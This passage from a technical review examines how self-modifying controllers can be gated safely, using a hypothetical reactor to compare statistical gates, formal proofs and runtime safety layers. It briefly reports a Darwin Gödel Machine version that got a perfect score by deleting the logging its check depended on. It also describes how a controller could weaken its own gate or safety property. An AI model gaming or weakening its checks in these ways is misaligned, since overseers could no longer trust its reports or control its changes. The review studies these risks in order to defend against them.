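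The original experiments mostly tested training settings for image classifiers. On one benchmark, the gate accepted one of ten proposals, with a reported gain of 5.5 percentage points over 30 paired runs. On a larger benchmark, one change looked 2.9 points better in screening, but no proposal passed confirmation. In a later revision, Wu and colleagues correct the 5.5-point gain to the 1.5 points found in matched runs, because the original figure came from a comparison with a different baseline. They also no longer count a positive result on another image benchmark as certified, because its confidence bound was below zero.

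The revision adds more careful experiments. One simulated 2,000 histories of a program repeatedly changing the settings of a numerical integration method. When the program adopted every change that passed a short screening, 76.5% of the histories contained at least one bad change. With the statistical Gödel machine, none did, but it took about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary confirmation test at a fixed 5% level, with no lifetime budget, also let through no bad changes and needed less work.

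The two methods did differ in a synthetic experiment. Over 40 rounds, the budget cut the share of histories with any false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all of the false acceptances it prevented were changes that would have neither helped nor harmed the system, and the systems with a budget improved less. The experiments confirm that the budget limits false acceptances, but they don't show that it prevents much harm.

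They also show how quickly a strict gate can stall improvement. With at most 512 observations per test, a modest real improvement had a 29% chance of acceptance at a fixed 5% level, 4.6% at the tenth confirmation and 1% at the fortieth. Even the best possible test with the same number of observations would have accepted it only 15% of the time at the tenth confirmation. The reactor controller would make its fortieth proposal in about ten weeks.

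For a hazardous process, what to bet on matters more than the schedule. Wu and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not limit rare, catastrophic losses. A control law that holds the pressure slightly lower in 999 disturbances and bursts the vessel in the thousandth would win nearly all its bets. The reactor's gate should therefore count demands on the trip rather than measure average pressure.

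Gao and colleagues tried to make the gate less conservative by limiting the expected share of bad updates among those accepted, instead of the chance of accepting any bad update. Their method also corrects for reused test data, but they have no way to calculate the right size of the correction from the data. In their comparison, two versions of the statistical Gödel machine accepted a total of three updates across all runs. The new method produced the largest average improvement, and only 2.8% of the updates it accepted failed to improve the agent.

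This rule works well for quiz scores but poorly for safety. If 1% of the reactor's 171 yearly installations were unsafe, the plant would get 1.7 unsafe updates a year, more than eight times as many as in the original example. The guarantee also doesn't cover small losses. In the experiments, an update counted as unacceptable only if it lowered the true score by at least ten percentage points, so smaller losses could add up.

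### Scrivens's limit on classifier gates

If levels must keep shrinking, and good updates fail more often as they shrink, a gate might eventually accept almost nothing. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, worked out conditions under which this has to happen. Let δ be the false acceptance rate at a given step and TPR, the true positive rate, be the chance that the gate accepts a safe change. Scrivens requires two things of a self-improving system:

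- The values of δ over all future steps add up to a finite total, so that the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe change.
- The values of TPR add up to infinity, so that the system never stops accepting safe changes.

A classifier gate measures some features of the changed controller and accepts it if they fall within a certain region. Usually safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any region that contains safe changes contains some unsafe ones too. To let fewer unsafe changes through, the gate has to shrink the region, and it loses safe changes as it does so. Scrivens expresses this as

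TPR ≤ *C* · δ^β,

where *C* and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1. The proof writes TPR as an integral, over the accepted region, of how much more common each measurement is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, then splits this into a constant, *C*, and a power of the region's unsafe probability, δ^β.

Suppose δ falls as 1/*n*² and β is 2/3. The sum of δ is finite, as the first condition requires. But TPR falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^(4/3), so its sum is also finite and the gate fails the second condition. Scrivens proves the same for any schedule that falls as 1/*n*^*p* with *p* greater than 1, as long as the two distributions are not too different.

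Because plants operate for a finite time, Scrivens also calculates a ceiling on acceptances for *N* proposals with a total error budget of *B*. The best possible classifier accepts at most *N* times its true positive rate when its false positive rate, δ, is *B*/*N*. If the measurements of safe and unsafe changes follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart, and *B* is 1, the ceiling is 18 acceptances in 1,000 proposals and only 87 in a million. A gate that made no errors and accepted half of all proposals would accept 500,000 of that million.

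These figures depend heavily on how far apart the distributions are. The next table applies the same formula to the reactor's original false acceptance rate and to the stricter rate that would keep the five-year risk at 1%.

| Separation, in standard deviations | Safe changes accepted at δ = 2% | Safe changes accepted at δ = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 48% | 6% |
| 3.3 | 89% | 41% |

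A gate that accepts about 90% of safe proposals and 2% of unsafe ones is already in the bottom row. If the operator tightened it to accept only one in 5,000 unsafe proposals, it would still accept about 80 safe updates a year. At the same limit, a gate in the top row would accept about one safe update a year. For a plant with a limited life, the quality of the evidence matters more than what happens after infinitely many updates.

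Scrivens acknowledges that the main theorem does not cover some schedules that fall very slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), and that the best classifier might meet both conditions under them. The finite ceiling still applies, though Scrivens derives its slow growth only for normal distributions. Scrivens also acknowledges that the results may not apply to discrete changes, and that a classifier may be good enough for a deployment of 100 steps or fewer.

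The theorem also assumes that the evidence about each change does not keep improving. The reactor's failure-free test violates this assumption because it gets longer as the levels shrink. A good law passes that test with probability δ^0.1, which has the same form as Scrivens's bound. If δ falls as 1/*k*², this probability falls only as 1/*k*^0.2, so the sum of the probabilities over all updates is infinite. The gate therefore never completely stops passing good laws, as long as the operator can keep running longer tests and can trust the simulator.

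Wu and colleagues prove that a gate with a finite budget will almost certainly accept only finitely many updates if the strength of the evidence for each proposal has a fixed cap. They add that the result may not hold if the evidence grows, and that with 512 observations per test, their bound is far too large to predict when acceptances will stop.

### Eighteen classifiers and a distance check

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), a companion paper, tested the theory on a small neural network with 240 parameters. The network steered a simulated robot around three obstacles, and a changed network counted as unsafe if the robot hit an obstacle. About 19% of random changes to a safe network left it safe.

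All eighteen classifier gates failed the two conditions. A neural network trained only at the start accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, so it hardly told them apart. A version that retrained every 50 steps accepted nothing after step 42. A deeper network classified its training examples perfectly but still let through at least 52 unsafe changes in testing.

These failures are weaker evidence against testing than they may seem. Most of the classifiers judged a controller from its parameters, or from summaries of them, without running it. Any classifier with a constant false acceptance rate above zero also fails the first condition, however low that rate is, because the sum of the rate over an endless series of updates is infinite.

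Gates that ran the controller did better. When Scrivens let three methods from safe reinforcement learning simulate every test scenario in full, two made no false acceptances. Scrivens objects that this amounts to repeating the check that defines safety in the experiment, with much more computation. The full check took 410 milliseconds, so 200 checks a year would take 82 seconds. A realistic reactor simulation takes hours, but the operator has 44 hours for each proposal.

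Scrivens's alternative was a distance check called a Lipschitz ball. It starts from a controller that is safe in 100 test scenarios and stays at least 0.326 units from every obstacle. A Lipschitz constant, here 44.57, limits how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. Dividing 0.326 by 44.57 gives a radius of 0.0073. If the new parameters are less than 0.0073 from the old ones, the path shifts by less than 0.326, and the robot cannot hit anything in those scenarios. This is a proof, and checking a change against it takes a hundredth of a millisecond.

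The check accepted all 500 random changes, and all were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same score. These changes were also about 30 times smaller than the ones given to the classifiers. When Scrivens tried the check on changes of the original size, it accepted none. The typical change was 0.0051 long, and applying three in a row would usually have gone outside the ball, so the 500 changes cannot have built on one another.

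The changes were not improvements either, because Scrivens counts any safe change as useful. When the software searched for better parameters inside the ball, performance rose by about 3% before the software had used 95% of the radius.

Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant by measuring how strongly the path responded to about 300 sampled changes and multiplying the largest response by 2.5. This estimate could be too low, because samples can miss the most sensitive direction. For a controller of the same size, the constant that Scrivens could prove gave a radius of only 0.0021, which nearly all of the 500 changes would have exceeded. The method worked with proven constants on networks of up to 17,408 parameters, but only for very small changes.

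The software can go further by chaining balls together. It moves to the best controller inside the ball, repeats the full safety check there, calculates a new radius and continues. Ten moves improved the robot's performance by about 10%, while its safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, one of five runs produced six false acceptances in 400 checks. Chaining also depends on the full check at each move. When Scrivens applied chaining to a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the model passed a ten-question safety test at the end of training, but in a second run it did not pass a 50-question test.

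Both papers are single-author preprints, but the argument behind the distance check is simple and sound, and engineers already use a version of it. For example, the reactor's analysed gain range, from 0.8 to 1.6, is a ball with one parameter. A gain inside that range uses none of the error budget as long as the analysis still describes the plant.

A rewritten control law has no such radius, because a one-character edit can reverse what it does. Scrivens restricts the theory to continuous parameters, so neither the limit on classifiers nor the distance check applies directly to code. To eliminate the risk of a false acceptance, the operator would need a proof about the new code itself.

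## What does a formal proof of a change establish, and what does it cost?

The Gödel machine follows the strictest rule anyone has proposed for self-modifying software. It installs only rewrites that it has proved beneficial. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies this rule to every part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

The program starts with axioms about its hardware, its rewards and costs, its surroundings and its own initial code. A search routine then generates possible rewrites, each with an attempted proof. The proof must show that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility over the rest of the machine's life than leaving the program unchanged. An unchanged program would continue the search, so a successful proof also shows that it is not worth waiting for a better rewrite.

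Such a proof for the reactor controller would need axioms about feed quality, coolant prices, wear and every later rewrite the controller might make. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, because its axioms are too weak or it runs out of time. He also describes a relaxed version that only has to prove a rewrite will not make things worse, but that proof must still cover the machine's whole future.

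*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. It gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which may help with one language model but confuse another.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Suppose such a gate existed and always gave an answer. Someone could then write a program that runs the gate on its own code, performs badly if the gate accepts it and performs well if the gate rejects it. The gate would be wrong about this program whether it accepted or rejected it.

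### Benchmarks in place of proof

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own Python code, while the language model inside it stays fixed. Each new version attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest versions attempt another 140. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of tasks, compared with 20% for the original, on SWE-bench, which involves changing existing software projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

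The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a new version to its archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The score only affects how often the system builds on that version. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. Accepting a worse version does no harm in a sealed test environment, but a reactor cannot run a worse control law to find out what it might lead to. The system also has no limit on its chance of accepting a bad change, unlike Wu and colleagues' statistical version.

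In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to stop a language model from claiming to have used tools when it had not. They checked the agent's logs for special markers. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, without solving the problem. Such cheating was more common when the agent could see the checking functions. A reactor controller that can read or edit its own gate could find similar shortcuts.

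### Better, or still safe

Before installing a new control law, a plant operator needs to know that it keeps a stated safety property, such as holding the temperature within 10 degrees of its setpoint. The operator does not need proof that the new law is better than the old one, because if it wastes coolant, the plant loses some money and the operator can restore the old law.

A safety property is usually easier to prove because it concerns one version at a time and doesn't require a forecast of that version's total future reward. Often a proof about a single step is enough, because a process that starts in a safe region never leaves it if no step can take it out.

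Moser and colleagues' argument still applies, because it covers almost any property of what a program does. No gate can accept all safe programs and reject all unsafe ones. But a safety gate doesn't have to accept every safe change. It can install only the changes it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some safe ones.

A fixed safety property also prevents gradual decline, because every version has to meet it. A gate that requires improvement on a limited test does not prevent this decline. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score but lower the true score.

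Engineers have several ways to prove a safety property, and each relies on different assumptions.

| Method | What goes in | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A simplified model of the control logic, and a property | The property holds in every state the model can reach | The code behaves like the model |
| Deductive verification | Source code, with a contract for each function | Each function keeps its contract for every permitted input | The contracts are adequate and the compiler is correct |
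| Barrier certificate or reachability analysis | Equations for the process and its controller, with limits on disturbances | The process never leaves the safe region | The equations and limits match the plant |
| Proof-carrying code | A new program with its own proof | The program meets a fixed safety policy | The policy and the proof checker are correct |

### Model checking

A model checker explores every state a model can reach. Suppose the reactor's control logic has three modes (start-up, normal and hold), a feed valve that is open or closed, and a coolant pump that is working or failed. That makes 12 possible states. The property to check is that the feed valve never stays open after the pump has failed.

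The tool starts at the initial state, follows every possible transition and records each new state until no more appear. If it reaches a forbidden state, it reports the path that led there. For example, the pump might fail during start-up, when the new code checks it only in normal mode. An engineer, or the controller itself, can use this path to correct the code.

The number of states grows quickly as signals are added. Adding 20 on/off signals would raise the 12 states to about 12.6 million, and adding 40 instead would raise them to about 13 trillion. Model checkers can merge or skip states that make no difference to the property, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that these techniques have limits. A model that leaves out detail may also produce false alarms.

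Model checking is well suited to finding faults that depend on an unusual order of events. According to Malhotra and colleagues, formal analysis of the control software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe found five timing faults before launch. The developers believed that testing would have missed them. A fault of the same kind later interrupted the probe's operations in flight.

### Deductive verification

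Deductive verification works on the program's source code. Engineers give each function a contract, which states what must be true when the function is called and what will then be true when it returns. For the coolant-valve function, the contract might require an ordinary number as input and guarantee a command between 0 and 100%. A tool turns the code and contract into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. If the function contains a loop, someone usually has to supply an invariant, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats.

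The proof covers every input the contract permits. If the function could receive "not a number" from a failed sensor calculation, the proof that its caller meets the contract should fail, and the engineers would find the gap.

Static analysis is a related but more automatic method. It can prove, without a contract, that a program never divides by zero or reads outside an array. Malhotra and colleagues report that engineers used it to show that flight-control software on the Airbus A340 and A380 was free of arithmetic and memory faults. Such a proof doesn't establish that the software moves the control surfaces correctly.

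Engineers went further with the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro. They proved the software's logic before writing the code, and used proof in place of all unit testing, the testing of individual pieces of code. The developers have reported no faults since the line opened in October 1998. Malhotra and colleagues give this account second-hand, and several of them work for a company that sells formal verification. Even so, the case shows that a public transport system can run for decades on proven software.

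### A barrier certificate for the reactor

To show that the vessel stays cool, engineers need equations for the process as well as proofs about the code. A barrier certificate is a formula that is negative or zero inside a safe region and positive in every unsafe state. If no step of the process can turn it positive, the process stays safe.

Suppose the controller reads the temperature once a minute, and let *x* be the number of degrees above the setpoint. Without any correction, a deviation grows by 10% a minute, because a hotter reaction gives off more heat. Each extra percentage point of coolant-valve opening takes 0.5 degrees off the next reading. Variations in the feed, *d*, add or subtract up to 3 degrees. With a gain of *K*, the controller opens the valve by an extra *Kx* points, so the next deviation is

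*x*′ = 1.1*x* − 0.5*Kx* + *d*.

The reactor starts within 5 degrees of its setpoint, and any deviation beyond 10 degrees is unsafe. As the barrier, we can use *B*(*x*) = *x*² − 100. The proof has to establish three things:

- *B* is not positive at the start. It is at most 25 − 100, or −75.
- *B* is positive in every unsafe state, because *x*² is more than 100 there.
- If *B*(*x*) is not positive, neither is *B*(*x*′). Since *x* is then between −10 and 10, the next deviation is at most 10 × |1.1 − 0.5*K*| + 3 degrees in either direction.

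Only the last condition depends on the gain.

| Gain | Largest next deviation | Largest value of *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (old) | 8 degrees | −36 | Proved |
| 1.3 (new) | 7.5 degrees | −44 | Proved |
| 0.8 (bottom of analysed range) | 10 degrees | 0 | Just proved |
| 0.6 | 11 degrees | 21 | Not proved |

The new gain passes the check, which takes one line of arithmetic. A failed check doesn't always mean a change is dangerous, because a different barrier might still prove it safe. A gain of 0.6, however, is dangerous. If the reactor starts 5 degrees too hot and the feed adds 3 degrees every minute, the deviation passes 10 degrees in the fourth minute.

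Reachability analysis is another way to answer the same question, by calculating every state the process could reach. With the old gain, a reactor that starts within 5 degrees of its target temperature can be 5.5 degrees off after a minute and 5.75 after two, but never more than 6. With the new gain, the limit is about 5.5 degrees. For a real reactor with many interacting variables, the tools have to approximate the set of reachable states with a larger, simpler one, so they sometimes reject safe changes.

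The same barrier also works for a rewritten control law. If the law opens the valve by *u* extra points, the last condition holds as long as

2.2*x* − 14 ≤ *u* ≤ 2.2*x* + 14

for every *x* from −10 to 10. This is a contract that deductive verification can prove about the code. Suppose the new law leaves the valve alone within 6 degrees of the setpoint and applies the old gain beyond that. It meets the contract. If it left the valve alone within 7 degrees, it would fail, because a deviation of 7 degrees could grow to 10.7 in the next minute. The six-degree law may not be an improvement, since it lets the temperature drift by up to 9.6 degrees, but it is safe under the stated assumptions.

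Using one barrier for every version also makes switching between versions safe. If each version had its own barrier, the gate would have to check that the reactor's current state lay inside the new version's barrier before switching.

Scrivens's distance check is a similar kind of proof for small parameter changes. The contract has the advantage of allowing large code changes, provided the commands stay within bounds.

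### Proof-carrying code

With proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program also provides a proof that it meets the recipient's safety policy. The recipient uses the program to determine what the proof must show, then runs a simple checker on the proof. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, because the checker rejects any proof that doesn't match the program.

This arrangement suits the reactor well. The controller submits a new control law with a proof that it meets the valve contract, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the proof. Finding the proof may take hours, but checking it is usually much faster. The checker ignores the controller's description of the change, so a misleading description can't affect the result. The controller must not be able to modify the contract or the checker, or it could get a change accepted by weakening them.

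The proof may still rest on a bad assumption. Basir (2010) warns in *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code* that proofs about generated code are often complex and may depend on assumptions that nobody has justified. Basir's remedy was to generate a safety case automatically from the proof, so that reviewers could see the proof's assumptions. The method was tried on spacecraft guidance code from NASA's Project Constellation.

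### What a proof leaves open

The reactor's barrier proof is correct, but the real plant could still overheat if it differs from the equations. The table uses the new gain of 1.3 and starts from the worst point in the safe region.

| Difference from the model | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 degrees |
| Deposits reduce the coolant's effect from 0.5 to 0.3 degrees per point | 10.1 degrees |
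| The temperature transmitter reads 4 degrees low | 10.1 degrees |
| The valve is normally 95% open, so it can open by only 5 more points | 11.5 degrees |
| The program misses two updates in a row, so the valve stays at its normal opening for two minutes | 18.4 degrees |

The code is the same in every row. With the deposits, the old gain also fails, so rejecting the update would not have kept the plant safe. The proof also covers only the moments when the controller takes a reading, and it uses exact temperatures, whereas a computer rounds them.

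The specification may be wrong as well. The barrier limits temperature, but the vessel could burst if a side reaction produced gas at a permitted temperature. Similarly, a controller could prove that the slower pressure filter meets its contract for smoothing the signal, but the proof would not show that the trip now acts 9 seconds later unless someone had included the trip's response time in the property.

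Errors can also enter between the proof and the running program. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin lists a design that changes after the proof, a faulty code generator, a compiler that subtly changes the program's behaviour, and altered processor microcode. He also identifies 26 tasks for which industry has mature formal methods, from analysing requirements to calculating the longest time a program can take. A rule that requires only "formal methods" is therefore too vague. It should specify the property to be proved and whether the proof must cover the design, the source code or the installed program.

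Proof tools can contain bugs. Donaldson and colleagues tested commercial programs that check whether a hardware design matches its C-language description, and found that several could "prove" false results. Manufacturers had relied on these programs to approve designs.

An error in the reactor's equations, like a flaw in a simulator, would affect all 200 proofs in a year in the same way. If there is a 1% chance that the equations are wrong throughout the year in a way that matters, the chance that the error lets through at least one unsafe update is at most 1%, compared with 18% for the earlier test-based gate. But if the equations are wrong, the gate could accept many unsafe updates.

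### The cost of the first proof

The best-known figures come from seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). Its developers proved that its 8,700 lines of C code match a formal specification. According to Donaldson, the proof and its supporting libraries took up about 200,000 lines.

Estimates of the effort vary. *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015) gives about 11 person-years, and *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives about 12, or $350 per line of code, around $3 million in total. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives 22, probably because it also counts the tools and methods the team had to develop. The team believed that, with experience, a similar project could take eight person-years, about twice the estimate for building such a kernel without a proof.

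Proofs of smaller programs can also take a lot of work. *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Memory Management* (2023) describes a proof for the memory manager in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. The code is about 400 lines of C. The project took 26 person-months, with 14 spent on the memory manager itself and the rest on work such as a reusable proof framework. The memory manager needed more than 40 lines of specification and proof for each line of code, largely because several tasks could use it at once.

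Larger properties take much more work to prove. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, reports that effort in seL4 grew in proportion to the length of the proof, which grew with the square of the size of the property. On that pattern, dividing a property into ten independent parts of equal size would cut the total work by 90%. The valve contract is a single inequality, so an automatic solver might prove it in seconds for a simple control law. Proving that all the controller's tasks share memory correctly could take months.

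### The cost of proving it again

For a controller that changes 200 times a year, the work of redoing the proof matters more than the work of the first one. When the seL4 team added a feature called reply capabilities, updating the proofs took about a person-year. If only five of the reactor's 200 yearly changes required that much proof work, the plant would need five full-time proof engineers.

Most changes need less work. Malhotra and colleagues recommend repeating only the proofs that a change invalidates. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting the claims in a safety case into valid, invalid and uncertain after each change. Engineers would label each claim in advance with the effort needed to renew its evidence, then choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review. The paper applies only the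 design stage of this method, to an example nuclear inspection robot, so how much effort it would save after a real change is unknown.

Reusing proofs also depends on keeping changes small. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an effort to add protection against information leaks through timing to seL4, whose proofs had by then grown to more than a million lines. The researchers had to design the extension so that it disturbed the existing proofs as little as possible. A controller that rewrites its code freely would not do this unless its designers required it.

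Donaldson explains that renaming a variable or reordering some statements can make an automatic solver fail on a proof it previously completed. Amazon Web Services engineers working on a formally verified authorisation system reported that such failures became more common as the code grew, and eventually delayed releases. At the reactor, such a failure would block a safe update rather than admit an unsafe one, but the operator may be tempted to bypass a gate that often rejects harmless changes.

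### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have recently made proofs much easier to write. Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015 before turning to software testing, describes the leading language models of late 2025 as a step change. They suit this work because even a proof that is hard to find can be easy to check. If a model invents a false argument, the proof checker rejects it, and only time is lost.

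The most detailed test is in Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The two MIT researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop a new proof framework. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines, other tools generated about 330,000 more, and Rocq, a conventional proof checker, checked the result.

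The agents had help from the researchers, who designed the overall approach, were closely involved in the specifications, and gave instructions about three times as long as their paper. This project and seL4 also proved different properties, so 102 days and 12 person-years are not directly comparable. Still, verifying a whole kernel in a few months is striking for so small a team.

The work uncovered 13 bugs, including several that tests had missed. For example, developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that started in a different memory-management mode from the one in the official hardware specification. On hardware that followed the specification, the kernel would not have handled the resulting interruptions. A reactor simulator with the wrong default setting could hide a fault in the same way.

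One bug appeared only when the researchers tried to combine two proofs. xv6 had two routines that sent characters to the same serial port. The agents had proved each routine correct separately, but each proof assumed that its routine had sole control of the port's transmission buffer. If both routines found space in the buffer at the same moment, they could overfill it. Similarly, the reactor's filter and trip might each meet their contracts, yet the trip could still act too late. A gate should therefore require a proof of the combined property, as well as proofs about the parts that changed.

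Another bug was in the official model of the processor, which the proof relied on. The researchers found it because it kept them from completing a proof. An error that made the proof easier might have gone unnoticed.

The main theorem restricts what the system may output but does not guarantee that it outputs anything. A trip that never acted could satisfy such a property, so the property for the reactor must include a deadline for closing the feed valve.

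#### Repairing proofs after a change

For self-modifying software, the results on repair matter more than the original 102 days. The proof covers the exact program that runs on the processor, and any change to the source code alters addresses and instructions throughout that program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours after each change. They doubt human engineers would have been willing to do this each time.

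Several hours would fit into the 44 hours between the reactor controller's proposals. But the changes to xv6 were mainly bug fixes and minor adjustments by people who understood the proof, so the result doesn't show how often an agent could repair a proof after another program rewrote a whole control law. The agents also wrote highly specialised proofs that were quick to check but would be hard for people to maintain, so a plant that adopted this approach might depend on AI for every later repair.

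AI also helps less with the specification. Donaldson warns that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the statement being proved. If the reactor controller could write both the control law and the property, it might prove only that valve commands stay between 0 and 100%, which does not ensure that the vessel stays cool. People should therefore write and review the property, and the controller should have to prove that same property each time it changes the control law. Donaldson also doubts that AI will remove the basic limits of automatic methods such as model checking, because a language model cannot reduce the number of states in a system.

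These advances make it reasonable to require proof for more code changes than before, particularly when the property to be proved is short and stays the same. The valve contract is a good candidate, even when the control law is completely rewritten. Tests are still needed to show that the real reactor matches the equations behind the contract, which assume that deviations grow by no more than 10% a minute, the coolant has its expected effect and the feed adds no more than 3 degrees.

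## Can a fixed safety layer let most changes go without proof?

A proof that a new control law meets the valve contract has to cover every temperature at which the law might run. The operator could instead leave the law unproven and use a small program that never changes to check each command just before it reaches the valve. If a command was unacceptable, a simple controller would take over. With this runtime safety layer, the reactor's controller could rewrite itself 200 times a year without anyone repeating the proof.

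The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers designed to let plants upgrade their software while running, even if the new modules contained errors (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process that deposits thin films. People wrote the upgrades then, but the argument for Simplex doesn't depend on who writes them.

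### A simple program guarding a complex one

The general idea comes from Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, a system can keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains this with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting method is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast method and pass its output through a small verified checker, which confirms that the items are in order and that none has changed or gone missing. If the output is wrong or late, the system uses the slow method. The result is always correct, whatever code the fast method contains.

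Control commands are harder to check because nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Sha's solution is to have a monitor check where each command from the complex controller could take the plant. The monitor rejects the command if the plant could reach a state from which the simple controller could not recover it. Otherwise, it lets the command through.

A Simplex system has a complex controller that may change, a simple verified controller that stays fixed, and a monitor that switches between them. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

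### Deriving the switching condition

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while recovery is still possible, which may be well before the plant reaches an unsafe state. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues call a state recoverable if the simple controller can take over there and keep the plant safe indefinitely.

We can work out the recoverable states for the reactor from its temperature equation,

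*x*′ = 1.1*x* − 0.5*u* + *d*,

where *u* is the extra valve opening in percentage points. As before, the feed effect *d* is at most 3 degrees either way, and a deviation *x* beyond 10 degrees is unsafe. Let the simple controller be the old control law, with its gain of 1.2. Suppose also that the valve normally stands 92.5% open, so it can open by only 7.5 more points and take at most 3.75 degrees off the next reading.

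At the hottest recoverable temperature, *R*, a fully open valve just stops the temperature from rising under the worst feed:

1.1*R* − 3.75 + 3 = *R*, so *R* = 7.5.

Above 7.5 degrees, the simple controller cannot guarantee recovery. If the reactor starts at 8 degrees, the worst feed would push it past 10 degrees in 17 minutes, even with the valve fully open.

The monitor should therefore accept a command only if the next reading cannot exceed 7.5 degrees:

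1.1*x* − 0.5*u* + 3 ≤ 7.5, or *u* ≥ 2.2*x* − 9.

A similar condition stops the controller from overcooling the vessel. The control law from the last section leaves the valve alone within 6 degrees of the setpoint. At 6 degrees above it, the law commands no extra opening, but the condition against overheating requires at least 4.2 points. If the monitor let the command through, the next reading could be 9.6 degrees. That is still safe, but two more minutes of bad feed would take the reactor past 10 degrees even with the valve fully open. The monitor therefore switches to the simple controller, which opens the valve by 7.2 points, and the next reading is at most 6 degrees.

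The proof that this works is short. The reactor starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor accepts a command, the next state is recoverable too. If it rejects the command, the simple controller takes over from a recoverable state and keeps the reactor safe. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller calculates its commands, so rewriting that controller cannot invalidate it.

Yang and colleagues prove the general version, in which the monitor must also rule out unsafe states between readings. The monitor has to finish this calculation before the next decision is due. When decisions are further apart, it has to check further ahead and switch sooner.

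This caution limits the complex controller, which in the example can never use the range between 7.5 and 10 degrees. A better simple controller can recover from more states. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a method for designing such backup controllers with the largest possible safe region and a guarantee of timely recovery.

### Shields and safety kernels

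A safety layer can also correct a command without taking over. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that finds the safe command closest to the one the controller wanted. For the reactor at 6 degrees, the filter would change the command from 0 to 4.2 points, where the simple controller would have chosen 7.2. The complex controller keeps more influence, but the valve ends up exactly at the limit, with no margin for an error in the equation.

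Researchers often call such a layer a shield when it surrounds a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues note that a shield can work during training as well as afterwards, so the controller can explore without causing harm. However, a controller trained behind a shield may never experience the consequences of its bad commands and may come to rely on the shield's corrections. An operator should therefore record how often the shield intervenes and treat a rise after an update as a warning.

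*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a filter of this kind on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The aircraft completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. A human gave the commands, so the tests provide evidence about the filter but not about how a learned controller behaves behind it.

Self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, need similar protection. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety kernel between the AI planner and the equipment. The kernel checks each planned operation against declared limits and a simulation, then filters the commands during execution. The design draws on Safe-ROS, an earlier system for robots. In one of the paper's examples, a chemical reactor, the filter would act on heating, cooling and the addition of reagents.

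The kernel treats each operation like a database transaction, which either finishes or gets rolled back. Rollback works for a robot arm that has not yet moved, but not for a reagent that has already been added to a vessel. *Safe-SDL* also reports that current AI models do badly on a laboratory-safety benchmark, which is a good reason to want a kernel but not evidence that the kernel works.

### The aviation standard

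Aviation engineers call the approach runtime assurance, and they have a standard for it, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269-21. ASTM wrote it mainly for drones. The untrusted part is the "complex function", which may be a neural network or an off-the-shelf product with no development records. Around it go four trusted components:

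- An input manager checks incoming data for consistency.
- A safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both.
- A recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state.
- A switch passes on the output that the monitor selects.

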